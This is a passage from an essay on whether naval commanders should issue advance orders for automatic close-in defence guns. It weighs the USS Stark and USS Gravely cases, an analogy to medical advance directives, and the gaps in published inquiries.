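Such an order would also make a failure to act easier to judge. If Moncrief had left the gun in standby despite the order, he would have broken a specific instruction, and a prosecutor would not have had to infer his duty from general words about protecting the unit. If the order had told him to keep the gun in standby, whoever wrote it would have borne much of the responsibility. If nobody had written one, investigators could ask who should have. That could be the captain or his superiors, who had given their ships a script for radio warnings but apparently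 none for the gun.

The medical comparison does not by itself favour automation. Patients often use advance directives to refuse treatment, and a commander could likewise decide in advance to keep automatic fire off. Devitt's proposal supports a duty to decide carefully, while there is time, rather than a duty to reach a particular decision. But a patient mostly risks his own life, while a captain risks the lives of his crew and of anyone flying nearby. The captain should therefore have less freedom to choose as he likes, and his superiors have good reason to review his choice.

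Advance orders also carry risks. A crew may keep following an order after the situation has changed, or assume that anything the order doesn't list as a danger is safe. Stark's officers had already prepared for a harmless fly-past, and an order based on the same assumption could have made things worse.

### USS Gravely

Unlike Stark, the destroyer Gravely destroyed an incoming missile with its Phalanx gun, on 30 January 2024. The Houthi anti-ship missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship in the Red Sea. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) attributes this account to a senior defence official, who would not comment on why the crew had used the gun when the ship carried much longer-range weapons. Naval Gazing dates the incident slightly later, to February.

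It is unclear whether Gravely's gun was in automatic or manual. The distance of a nautical mile does not settle the question, because that is about 2,000 yards, the range at which Stark's older Phalanx would have opened fire in either mode. With a missile that close, a crew could not have counted on taking a gun out of standby in time, but an operator already at the panel could have given the order to fire a few seconds earlier.

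The Gravely case is good evidence for keeping a last line of defence ready, even on a ship with far better long-range weapons than Stark had. It is weak evidence for a duty to use automatic mode unless someone can show that the gun fired without an order and that an operator could not have given one in time.

The Navy's inquiries into the Truman strike group, published in 2025, faulted Gettysburg's captain for firing at American jets, so they do not help settle whether commanders have a duty to switch on automatic defences either. Cases like that come to light because a wrecked aircraft has to be explained. When a crew leaves a gun in standby and no missile comes, there is usually nothing to investigate, so the published cases probably understate how often captains make Brindel's mistake.
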